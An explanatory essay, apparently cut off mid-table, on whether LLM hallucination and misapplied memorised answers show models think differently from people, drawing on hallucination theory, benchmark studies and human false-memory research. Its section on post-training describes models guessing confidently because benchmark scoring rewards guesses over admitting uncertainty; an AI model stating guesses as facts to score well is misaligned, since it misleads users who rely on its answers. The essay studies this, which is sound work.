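# Whether hallucination and memorisation show that language models differ from human cognition

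## What the claim says and what would support it

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs that generate text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Two of their failures often come up in arguments about whether such programs think. One is hallucination, a plausible and confidently stated falsehood. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument* (2024), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports that ChatGPT generated a false claim that he had a pet chicken named Henrietta. His best guess was that the program had confused him with Gary Oswalt, the illustrator of *Henrietta Gets a Nest*.

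In the other failure, a model applies a remembered solution to a problem it does not fit. In an old riddle, a father and son are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because "he is my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024 people began giving chatbots a version that says outright that the surgeon is the boy's father, and the chatbots still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

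Many people draw a conclusion from cases like these. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Language models make errors of this kind.
2. People do not.
3. Systems that make different errors think differently.
4. So language models do not think as people do.

Nobody disputes step 1. Step 2 is a claim about human psychology, and the people who rely on it seldom check it. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, find the same habit in research on reasoning, where writers treat a model's uneven performance as proof that it is "not really reasoning" and leave readers to assume that people do better. People usually leave step 3 unstated. The opposing argument, "People do it too, so models think like people," also relies on an unstated assumption, that shared errors mean shared thinking, which is no safer.

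### How a language model comes by its answers

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they run a large body of text through a network of simple connected units and adjust the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the network predicts the text well. Given the words so far, w₁ to wₜ, the network computes a probability P(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ) for every possible next word or word fragment. A program then picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No step checks the text against the world, so *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) treats hallucination as an expected result of this sampling, not a malfunction.

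The second stage of training is post-training. On the podcast StarTalk (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer and 2024 Nobel laureate, describes the common method, in which people ask the model questions and rate its answers, and developers train it towards the highly rated answers. For the newer "reasoning" models, developers add worked examples of step-by-step reasoning and reward the model for reaching answers that a program can check (Millière and Rathkopf, *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, 2024).

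The network represents each word or idea as a pattern of activity across many units. In Hinton's example, "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" evoke nearly the same pattern, while "cat" and "dog" share some features (predator, possible pet) and differ in others. He thinks brains work this way too.

A model can draw on its weights and its context. The weights hold what it retained from training, and they stay fixed while someone uses it. The context is the text currently available to it, including the question, any documents and the conversation so far. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) demonstrates the difference with *The Gostak*, a text adventure game written in an invented vocabulary. Models fail completely when asked to define the game's words before playing and without web access. After ten minutes of play, one model identified a "dape" as a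 valid command, which is roughly correct. Its weights had not changed, so everything it had learned about the word was in the transcript of the game.

The two opening failures differ on this point. The model produced Henrietta from its weights, since nothing in its context mentioned a chicken. In the altered riddle, the context contained the right answer, but the model followed a pattern from its weights instead. A fair comparison with people has to account for this difference, because recalling a fact from years ago is not the same task as reading it off a page.

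### Three versions of the claim

"Models do not think as people do" is too vague to test. It could mean that models and people make errors at different rates, that they make errors on different items, or that different processes produce their errors. People switch between these meanings, but evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

Error rates are the easiest evidence to get, provided that people and models answer the same questions under similar conditions. Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenes with a blank to fill from two options. In one scene, a glass is on the table, Ali bumps something and the glass breaks, and the choice is whether Ali bumped the glass or the lamp. People chose correctly 71% of the time, GPT-5.2 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. These two models made fewer errors than people, which runs against the popular version of the claim.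 The difference also proves very little about thinking, because error rates can differ when the thinking is the same. A tired accountant, for example, makes more mistakes than a rested one while doing the same arithmetic. Model error rates also shift with every release.

Testing whether models and people struggle with the same items requires comparing their results question by question or category by category. The closest match to people in this study was Google's small model gemma-4-12b, which scored only 61% overall. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was weaker in finer-grained comparisons, falling to 0.40 on a follow-up set in which only the object in the scene changed. The high-scoring models matched people less well because they avoided mistakes that people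 commonly make. The same dataset could therefore be used to argue that models err like people or that they don't, depending on the model.

Even a perfect match between model and human errors could arise because models pick up error patterns from text that people wrote, as they pick up human spelling. Studdiford and Lupyan found that simple word statistics did not explain the agreement, but models could still have picked up the patterns from text in subtler ways.

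Most people care about the version of the claim that concerns process. Settling it requires evidence about what happens between question and answer, not just the answers themselves.

### Whether people make such errors

Psychologists long ago abandoned the idea that memory works like a recording. In Frederic Bartlett's well-known experiments, published in 1932, English readers retold a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", after various delays. They left out details they found strange and made others more familiar, turning canoes into boats, for example. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a memory each time from fragments and general expectations. Daniel Schacter, a Harvard psychologist, later argued that the resulting errors are by-products of a useful system, because recombining pieces of the past also lets people imagine the future. The World Economic Forum's *Our brains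 sometimes create 'false memories'* (2017) recounts work by Elizabeth Loftus in which suggestion also altered memories. People who watched a video of an accident and were then given misleading information came to believe that a yield sign had been a stop sign.

Hinton uses this research to argue that language models resemble people. He prefers to call the models' errors confabulations, the psychologists' word for false memories produced without intent to deceive. His example, made famous by Ulric Neisser's study, is John Dean, the White House counsel who testified under oath about Watergate meetings without knowing that tapes existed. Dean put people in meetings they had not attended and attributed remarks to the wrong speakers, but he conveyed the truth of the cover-up. Hinton says that chatbots, like people, construct what sounds plausible from connection strengths, and he takes their confabulating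 as a sign that they are "more like people, not less like people".

Marcus replies that people rarely make things up wholesale. The Dean case does not answer him, because Dean mixed up details of meetings that took place, whereas the chicken never existed. Hinton has also called Marcus's account of neural networks an example of confabulation, but this stretches the word so far that any mistaken theory would count as a false memory. Marcus's own evidence is also thin, because he relies on never having met anyone who invented something so outlandish except as a joke. Experiments are needed to establish whether healthy people produce whole false events, and under what pressure.

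Step 2 is weaker for misapplied patterns. Human reasoning depends heavily on what a problem is about, even where only its form should matter. People readily accept the invalid argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because they know that roses are flowers. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) tests whether models share this weakness. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas add that nearly all the adults they tested could define an even number, yet these adults often took 798 to be odd.

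In Studdiford and Lupyan's oddest result, people were told that coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, then asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. 79% correctly chose colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% did. The stew was no closer to the stove than the coffee had been, but people associate stew with stoves, and that familiar pattern seems to have prompted their answer, much as the familiar riddle prompted "mother". A reader who assumes the stove was mentioned for a reason will choose "warmer", and Studdiford and Lupyan concede that their scenes are somewhat ambiguous. But it's hard to see why that assumption should hold for stew and not for coffee.

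Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude from results like these that pattern matching is "a very human way of processing information", and that people do mathematics and science by supporting it with notation, diagrams and language. The blog post *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023) takes a middle position. It argues that some human thinking is like autocomplete, but that Hinton is wrong not to distinguish it from logical thinking. That seems right as far as it goes. If people think in more than one way, anyone arguing about whether models think "as people do" has to specify which way they mean.

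### From an error to a missing ability

Step 3 has a further weakness, which cognitive scientists know from studying people. They have distinguished competence from performance since Noam Chomsky did so in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Good performance and competence can each occur without the other. A student may pass by cheating without having the competence, or may know the material and fail because of nerves.

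Researchers accept that a person can pass a test without having the ability it measures, or fail it despite having that ability. Millière and Rathkopf complain that with models, researchers mostly consider the first possibility and forget the second. Their best example is a task that involves making a verb agree with a distant subject in sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. In an early comparison, people did better than models, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples into the models' context, the models did as well as the people or better.

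*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for a related bias, judging nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, anthropomorphism, which is reading human qualities into a model too readily. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) pairs anthropomorphism with "anthropodenial", the primatologist Frans de Waal's term for refusing to recognise a capacity because it does not look human.

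This makes the surgeon riddle harder to interpret than it first appears. A model that answers "mother" may be unable to follow the altered text, or it may be able to follow it but have the stock answer interfere. A defender can explain away any failure in this way, but the defence deserves credit when someone identifies the obstacle, removes it and gets a better result, as Lampinen did. By the same rule, human errors can't simply be excused as lapses of attention. Studdiford and Lupyan retested a second group of 70 people on questions they had got wrong. A wrong first answer raised the odds of a wrong second one nearly fourfold, and some participants defended their wrong answers.

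### From an output to a process

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon presented their program, the Logic Theorist, as a theory of how people solve problems. It had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) quotes the standard objection that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process". A correct proof does not show how the prover found it. They accepted this caution but thought it could be overdone, because they had specified a mechanism that could find the proofs, and the only specified alternative, trying every possibility, would have taken hundreds or thousands of years.

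Hinton and Lupyan can't give that reply as easily. Newell and his colleagues had written their program and could inspect each step, but Hinton describes a language model's weights as a trillion numbers that nobody quite understands.

Marcus makes the old objection that the same error can have many different causes. In *Humans versus Machines* he lists lying, misremembering, failing to think and being on drugs among the reasons people say false things. He argues that models have a single process, which reconstructs likely words, produces both truths and falsehoods, and never checks either. Misremembering weakens this contrast if Bartlett was right, because people's accurate and inaccurate memories would then also come from a single process of reconstruction. Hinton adds that people may feel no surer of the right details than of the wrong ones.

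The remaining difference in Marcus's contrast is that people can check their claims. In *LLMs are not like you and me—and never will be* (2025), he shows a GPT-5 list of Canadian prime ministers in which Mackenzie King died before he was born, an error that any sensible adult could have caught with a quick search. Lists of such errors go out of date quickly. The claim that models have no means of telling true from false output is more durable, and researchers can test it by looking inside the networks.

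Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues that language models differ from people even when they give the same answers. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), he describes asking 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The ratings were often similar, but the people's justifications appealed to facts, past events and experience, while the models' reflected patterns in language. Fewer hallucinations would therefore not change his view, and he and his co-authors also hold that adding search tools does not change the core process. But the justifications are outputs too, and people's explanations of their own judgements are an uncertain guide to how they reached them. There is no obvious reason to trust a model's explanations more.

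Newell and his colleagues had a better idea. They had the Logic Theorist print its intermediate results and proposed comparing these with the words of people thinking aloud. With language models, researchers can go further and disable parts of the system. Studdiford and Lupyan sorted attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, by whether they responded to the abstract relation in a scene ("north of") or to its particular content (a painting, a mountain). Disabling the content-sensitive heads sharply reduced the model's resemblance to people, while disabling the relation-sensitive heads reduced it less than disabling heads at random did.

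That is decent evidence that the human-like errors of these models come from something like pattern matching. The content-sensitive heads also mattered more for the models' accuracy, so general damage to the models may explain some of the lost resemblance, although the random control suggests it doesn't explain all of it. Researchers can't switch off the corresponding parts of a human participant, if there are any, so the evidence about people is still a pattern of right and wrong answers.

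## Theory: why training leads models to state falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. To explain such answers, they argue mathematically that pretraining pushes a model towards plausible falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reworked the argument for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

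### Judging statements and producing them

The first part links producing valid statements to recognising them. If a model's own probabilities poorly separate valid statements from false ones, the model must also produce false statements, and the theorem sets a minimum rate for these errors.

Every plausible text is either valid, and belongs to the set V, or an error, and belongs to the set E. For hallucination, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood, while "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text is assumed to come from a probability distribution p that never yields an error. This assumption favours the model, since real training text contains many errors. Pretraining produces p̂ ("p-hat"), the model's approximation of p. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text in E.

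Now imagine a quiz, which Kalai and colleagues call "Is it valid?". Half the items are valid texts from p, half are errors picked at random from E, and the task is to tell which is which. A language model can take this quiz without further training. One looks up the probability p̂ of each text and accepts the text as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The share of items this method gets wrong is err_iiv. The theorem is then:

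err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts that pass the quiz's cut-off and the total probability of those texts in the training distribution.

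The two ways to get a quiz item wrong are to accept an error and to reject a valid text. Each error appears in the quiz with probability 1/(2|E|), but it passes the cut-off only if the model would generate it with probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore generates accepted errors at least twice as often as they appear in the quiz. If many valid texts are rejected, texts below the cut-off have a lot of probability in the training distribution, and a well-calibrated model must give them about as much. Valid texts can account for only a little of that probability, at most |V|/|E| in total, because each gets no more than 1/|E|. The rest must fall on errors.

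Suppose the training distribution always gives a date for a certain person's birthday, but that date was missing from the model's training data and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Each day gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the quiz method rejects them all. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half the quiz, so err_iiv is 1/2. No answer passes the cut-off, so δ is 0. With "I don't know" as a second valid answer, the formula gives a lower bound on the model's error rate of 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

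The bound is informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues compare this condition to a weather forecaster's average predicted chance of rain matching how often it rains. The condition is weaker than calibration in the usual sense and requires no knowledge, since a model that gave every text the same probability would meet it. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the texts above the cut-off had too much or too little probability as a group, scaling the whole group down or up would improve the model's fit to the training text, and training works by finding such improvements.

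Some models never make errors, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything or one that only recites its training documents. Both are poor models of language, and both have a large δ in the formula. Post-training changes a model's probabilities, so a finished chatbot could also avoid errors, though Kalai and colleagues accept that it would then be poorly calibrated in their sense. Their result therefore doesn't prove that chatbots must hallucinate, and they don't claim that it does.

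### Facts that appear only once

A model's score on the quiz depends on the subject. Pretrained models rarely misspell, because spelling follows patterns, but knowing a million birthdays doesn't help a model work out another. For arbitrary facts like these, the *Nature* paper replaces err_iiv with the singleton rate, which one could count in the training text. This is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the text. If 200 of the text's 1,000 birthday statements concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, the rate is 20%. A pretrained model should then hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions, if people come up in the questions as often as they do in the text.

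The model may have memorised the birthdays of all 200 people. Their number matters because it indicates how many people the training text missed altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, then roughly a fifth of her future sightings will probably be of species she has never seen. Similarly, a model can only guess the birthdays that were missing from its training text. The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Training can't depend on answers that were not in the training text, so one can imagine drawing those answers at random after training has finished. On average, no method of accepting or rejecting answers then does better than a coin toss.

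With at least 99% probability, the full bound is:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the two middle terms subtract about one percentage point, so a singleton rate of 20% gives a minimum error rate of about 19%, less δ. A calibrated model can come close to this minimum. Kalai and colleagues describe one that memorises every answer it has seen. For people whose answers it has not seen, it gives a date as often as the training distribution does, but picks the date at random.

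Nearly all country capitals, by contrast, appear many times in training data, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem sets no minimum. Models rarely get capitals wrong. But the theorem doesn't rule out errors on common facts. References to books and articles tend to appear repeatedly, on web pages, in CVs and in other publications, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They similarly attribute errors in counting letters to the fact that models receive text in chunks longer than a letter. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Both explanations are plausible, but they mean that the singleton rate accounts for only some hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support it where it does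 apply.

### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 60% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a 1% chance would make guessing worthwhile. If each error instead lost three points, the same guess would earn 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining would be better. In general, if the penalty for an error is L points, guessing is better only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of three.

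Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench uses models to grade replies to real users' chats. Even there, a reply that fails to help may get 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair reply containing hallucinations may get 5 or 6.

A model can score higher on accuracy than another while giving many more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. Its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer most of the questions. When Kalai and colleagues added an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything. It got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini under the same instruction, and 76.7% wrong.

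They propose stating the scoring rule in every question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they are heavily penalised. In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models, both with and without a simple check against hallucination, in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | The same, with check | Score when told errors cost 1 point | The same, with check |
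|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check cut errors in every model, but it also cut accuracy, so a developer chasing accuracy would drop it. Under a stated penalty it raised every score. (Strictly, the instructions offered partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for errors.)

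Stating the rule helped even without the check. With a one-point penalty for errors, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the penalty was not stated and 0.18 when it was. But the models did not adjust enough. At stated penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, worse than a program that always answers "I don't know".

This is good evidence that accuracy scoring discourages a useful safeguard, but weaker evidence that leaderboards caused the models to guess. To establish that, someone would have to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare them.

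### Errors from limited storage

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that a model would make confident errors even if it answered only about facts it had seen in training, because it has limited room to store them. They assume a simplified world in which the training data contain every fact and the model may treat all other claims as false. The model only has to say how confident it is that any given plausible claim is one of the facts.

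Bloom filters, compact data structures for checking whether an item belongs to a set, have a version of this problem. A Bloom filter saves memory by storing a rough summary of the items instead of the items themselves. It never rejects a member of the set, but it sometimes accepts items that don't belong. Guo and Li extend the analysis to systems that give a confidence score instead of a yes or no. They prove that separating the scores for facts more cleanly from the scores for false claims takes more memory. The memory needed per fact, in bits, is at least the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of scores, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

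Guo and Li prove that a model short of memory minimises logarithmic loss, the usual measure of error in training, by giving every fact the same high confidence. It gives that same confidence to a fraction q of false claims and zero confidence to the rest. Forgetting some facts or giving every claim moderate confidence would produce a higher loss. Because false claims vastly outnumber facts, the model can't store which claims are false. It can only store a loose description that fits the facts, and some false claims fit it too.

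The share of false claims that get through, q, depends only on memory. With b bits per fact, q is 1/2ᵇ, so one false claim in eight gets through with three bits and one in 1,024 with ten. In the limit where facts are a vanishing share of all plausible claims, no finite memory brings q to zero. Requiring higher confidence before answering would not help either, because a cut-off strict enough to reject these false claims would also reject the facts.

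Guo and Li tested the prediction by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Some unlisted strings scored as high as listed ones. The network with 15,145 parameters used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors it made. When Guo and Li put more weight on recognising the listed strings, the networks wrongly accepted more unlisted ones. They also trained Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 random identification numbers or real book numbers. It used 14–22% more information than the minimum, and its pretraining did not measurably improve the trade-off.

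The match is impressive for such a simple theory, but recognising random strings is very different from writing someone's biography. Nobody knows how much of a large model's capacity is used to store birthdays, so nobody can calculate q for a real chatbot. The practical advice also differs from that of Kalai and colleagues. If storage is the limit, making a model answer more cautiously can reduce hallucinations only by making it refuse some questions it could have answered correctly. Giving the model documents to consult avoids the limit.

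### What this implies about human thinking

Neither theory depends on details peculiar to chatbots, so it is tempting to apply both to people. The 2025 paper's proof needs neither the transformer nor next-word prediction, and the paper notes that human speakers also produce one word at a time. On this analysis, hallucination comes from fitting a model to a distribution of text, by whatever method. This corrects the view of Quattrociocchi and his co-authors that it comes from sampling likely words.

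The part of the argument about missing knowledge also applies to people. Nobody can deduce a stranger's birthday, and the birdwatcher's reasoning applies to a person's reading as much as to a model's training data. But in a model, calibration turns these gaps into false statements, and people are not fitted to a distribution of text. People who write obituaries usually know when the deceased was born, and they give the date. A model calibrated to their text has to give dates about as often as they do, including for people whose dates it never saw. Someone who has read a thousand obituaries can still say that she doesn't know a stranger's birthday.

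So the theory describes a cause of false statements that people don't share, and those who think models differ from people can fairly cite it, but only for pretrained models. Most people use models that have also had post-training. For this stage, Kalai and colleagues compare models to students, who guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones, putting "September 30" when they could honestly say only "Sometime in autumn". They argue that people learn the value of admitting doubt outside school, whereas models are always in "test-taking" mode.

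The comparison between models and students is persuasive as an account of incentives, but it doesn't show that they think alike. The expected score from guessing is calculated the same way for any test-taker, including a program that picks answers at random. A bluffing student also usually knows that she is bluffing, and finding out whether a model has any comparable signal requires measurements inside the network.

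Guo and Li's theorem describes the best strategy for minimising one particular measure of error on facts without any pattern. It may look closer to human memory because brains also have limited storage, but Guo and Li did not test whether human memory minimises that error, and only experiments on people can show when they confabulate.

Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, divides hallucination into false memorisation, in which a system contradicts something it met before, and false generalisation, in which it extends its experience wrongly. Xu finds both in people as well as models. Many people falsely remember that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s, and anyone with limited observations could conclude that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. Because the future may not resemble the past, no learner can avoid false generalisation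 altogether. A system that answered "I don't know" whenever the answer was not in its memory would be useless. For example, a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2.

All of that is true of error in general but doesn't cover the disputed case. When a model is asked for a birthday it doesn't know, it has no pattern to extend, and it could decline to answer without losing anything useful. Calling a mistaken theory of the heavens a hallucination also makes the term too broad.

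### How much abstention varies between models

Similar language models hallucinate at different rates, which suggests that hallucination does not follow directly from being a language model. The firm Artificial Analysis measures these rates with a benchmark described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Models answer without search tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partly correct answers and abstentions.

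On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the most accurate model has a much higher hallucination rate than one of the smallest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The difference implies that about 12% of its answers are wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of its responses that were wrong among those that were not correct, is therefore roughly 57%. The lowest rates are 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 8% for Liquid AI's tiny LFM3-1.7B.

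Earlier models showed the same pattern. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 was 39% accurate and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku was only 16% accurate but had a rate of 26%. Among models whose size is public, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were more accurate but not consistently less prone to hallucinate. The rate does not depend only on which company made the model. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for an earlier Google model, on an earlier version of the test.

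Training can greatly change a model's hallucination rate while leaving its knowledge almost unchanged. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* compares two models of the same size, released in October 2025 and May 2026. The hallucination rate fell from about 93% to 37%, but accuracy rose only from 7.3% to 8.7%, so better knowledge can't explain much of the fall. For the newer model, Liquid AI added a training stage that rewarded abstention on questions beyond the model's reliable knowledge. It also tripled the pretraining text and made the model reason before answering, so the added stage can't explain all of the fall.

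An instruction alone can have a similar effect. GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate on SimpleQA, calculated with the AA-Omniscience formula, is about 25% with no scoring rule stated and 98% with an instruction to guess. The added sentence changed the rate without changing the network or its weights, so the rate alone is not a reliable sign of how a system thinks.

Jackson and colleagues tested only models, so there is no human rate to compare with these figures. A human rate would also be hard to interpret, because a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch.

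## Memory experiments: invented facts in models and in people

### Confabulation after brain damage

Some people with severe memory loss describe events that never happened and believe what they are saying. Clinicians call this confabulation. It occurs in dementia and in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking and a lack of vitamin B1. For example, a patient who has been in hospital for weeks may tell a doctor that he went to the office yesterday.

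*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations. One is that people normally check whether a memory fits with their other memories, with what they have just said and with the question, and that when this check fails, they report whatever they remember. Another is that patients lose track of time, so the man in hospital may be recalling a real day at the office from years ago.

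A further explanation is a failure of source monitoring, the ability to keep track of whether a memory came from something a person saw, heard about or imagined. Healthy people also make such mistakes. When researchers asked witnesses how fast two cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, some later remembered broken glass that had not been there. The question had suggested a detail that became part of their memory.

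De Boer and colleagues compare this with the errors of language models. They think "hallucination" is the wrong word for those errors, because a hallucination is a false perception and a text model perceives nothing. They think the word fits speech-recognition programs better, because these sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke.

Some of their parallels are functional, meaning that similar conditions produce similar errors. Both patients and models fill gaps with something plausible, and both are sensitive to loaded questions. A prompt such as "Explain why vaccines cause autism" assumes a falsehood, which makes a confident false answer more likely. Source monitoring is a looser functional parallel. Both patients and models make fluent statements that they can't trace to a source, but patients have lost the ability to do so, whereas a model's training never gave it a reliable record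 of where each fact came from.

Other parallels are mostly verbal. A patient's "memory gap" is a missing record of something he lived through, while a model's is a fact that was missing from its training text or is poorly stored in its weights. "Honest lying", an old term for confabulation, applies only to a speaker with sincere beliefs, and people dispute whether models have any. De Boer and colleagues also compare dopamine with a model's temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. They call this analogy functional, but even that seems too strong, since temperature is a single number and dopamine acts through several kinds of receptor with different effects across the brain.

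They are clear that the likeness is in behaviour and that the mechanisms differ. Using patients as the human side of the comparison is also a problem, because a working model's resemblance to a damaged brain hardly shows that it thinks as people normally do. Showing that requires a comparison with false memories in healthy people.

### The word-list test

Psychologists can produce false memories in a few minutes with the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) test. A participant studies a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream, blanket, tired, night, snore, nap". Every word is related to "sleep", but "sleep" itself is missing. Psychologists call the missing word the critical lure, and many participants are sure they remember it from the list.

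In a 1995 experiment by Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, people who wrote down the words they remembered from a list included the lure, a related word that had not been on the list, about 55% of the time. When they were instead asked whether a given word had been on the list, they accepted lures over 70% of the time, about as often as words that had been on it. Studies of models quote one figure or the other, but the higher one is the fair comparison for a yes-or-no test.

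In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave the test to GPT-4.1 and two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They told each model to act as a participant in a memory experiment and showed it 120 words from eight lists. They then gave it 48 words, half of which had been on the lists, and asked it to label each as old or new. GPT-4.1 recognised every studied word, but it also accepted 11.4% of the lures, compared with 5.3% of unstudied words.

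People accept most of the lures, while GPT-4.1 accepted roughly one per test, and Llama and Mistral accepted none. Cao and colleagues therefore overstate the similarity when they call these results highly consistent with the human effect.

Other researchers have found little or no effect. In *The Price of Meaning* (2026), language models accepted no lures. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues got the same result from six models in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026). An early version of *Strong Memory, Weak Control* by de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) also reported that larger models were largely immune, but the main text of the published version omits the test.

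Much of the disagreement comes from differences in scoring. Cao and colleagues looked for a difference between lures and other words, and GPT-4.1 showed a small one. Counting how often the lures work would instead suggest that they mostly fail. Model size doesn't explain the disagreement, because GPT-4.1 made errors that two much smaller models avoided.

The prompts differed too. Afendulev and colleagues used one list of eight to ten words at a time and asked, for example, whether "the exact word" sleep was in it, which practically tells the model to check the list. Cao and colleagues used far more words and told GPT-4.1 to act as a participant, which could have encouraged it to imitate one. They also took their lists from Roediger and McDermott, whose experiment is so famous that GPT-4.1's training data probably included descriptions of it. This could have led the model to reproduce the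 expected human error, or to recognise the test and avoid the error.

Language models can predict what people will remember, so they could reproduce some human memory errors by imitation, without having a memory that works like ours. In *Towards a psychology of machines* (Ulakci, 2025), ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rated the memorability of confusing sentences such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." Their ratings tracked how well 85 people later recognised the sentences.

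### Why models resist the lures

The simplest explanation is that the list is still in the model's context when the question arrives, whereas a person has to remember it. De Langis and colleagues measured how large this advantage is. Their six main models, all from 2024, repeated strings of 50 digits almost perfectly, while people manage about seven. Reversing the digits was much harder for the models. With 15 digits, Llama-3.1-70B succeeded 83% of the time and Qwen2-7B never did, though people can usually reverse only about five. So the models often failed to reorder digits that were still in their context.

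Afendulev and colleagues tested the explanation directly using hybrid models, which keep their context in two forms. One is a cache with an entry for each piece of text, which lets the model look up a particular word. The other is a fixed-size summary, which the model updates as it reads. The researchers had each model read a list, deleted one of the two forms and then asked about the lure. As a control, they asked about unrelated words, which appear in brackets below.

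| Model | Lures accepted with both forms | With the summary only (unrelated words) | With the cache only (unrelated words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 87% (10%) | 0% (0%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 89% (1%) | 1% (0%) |
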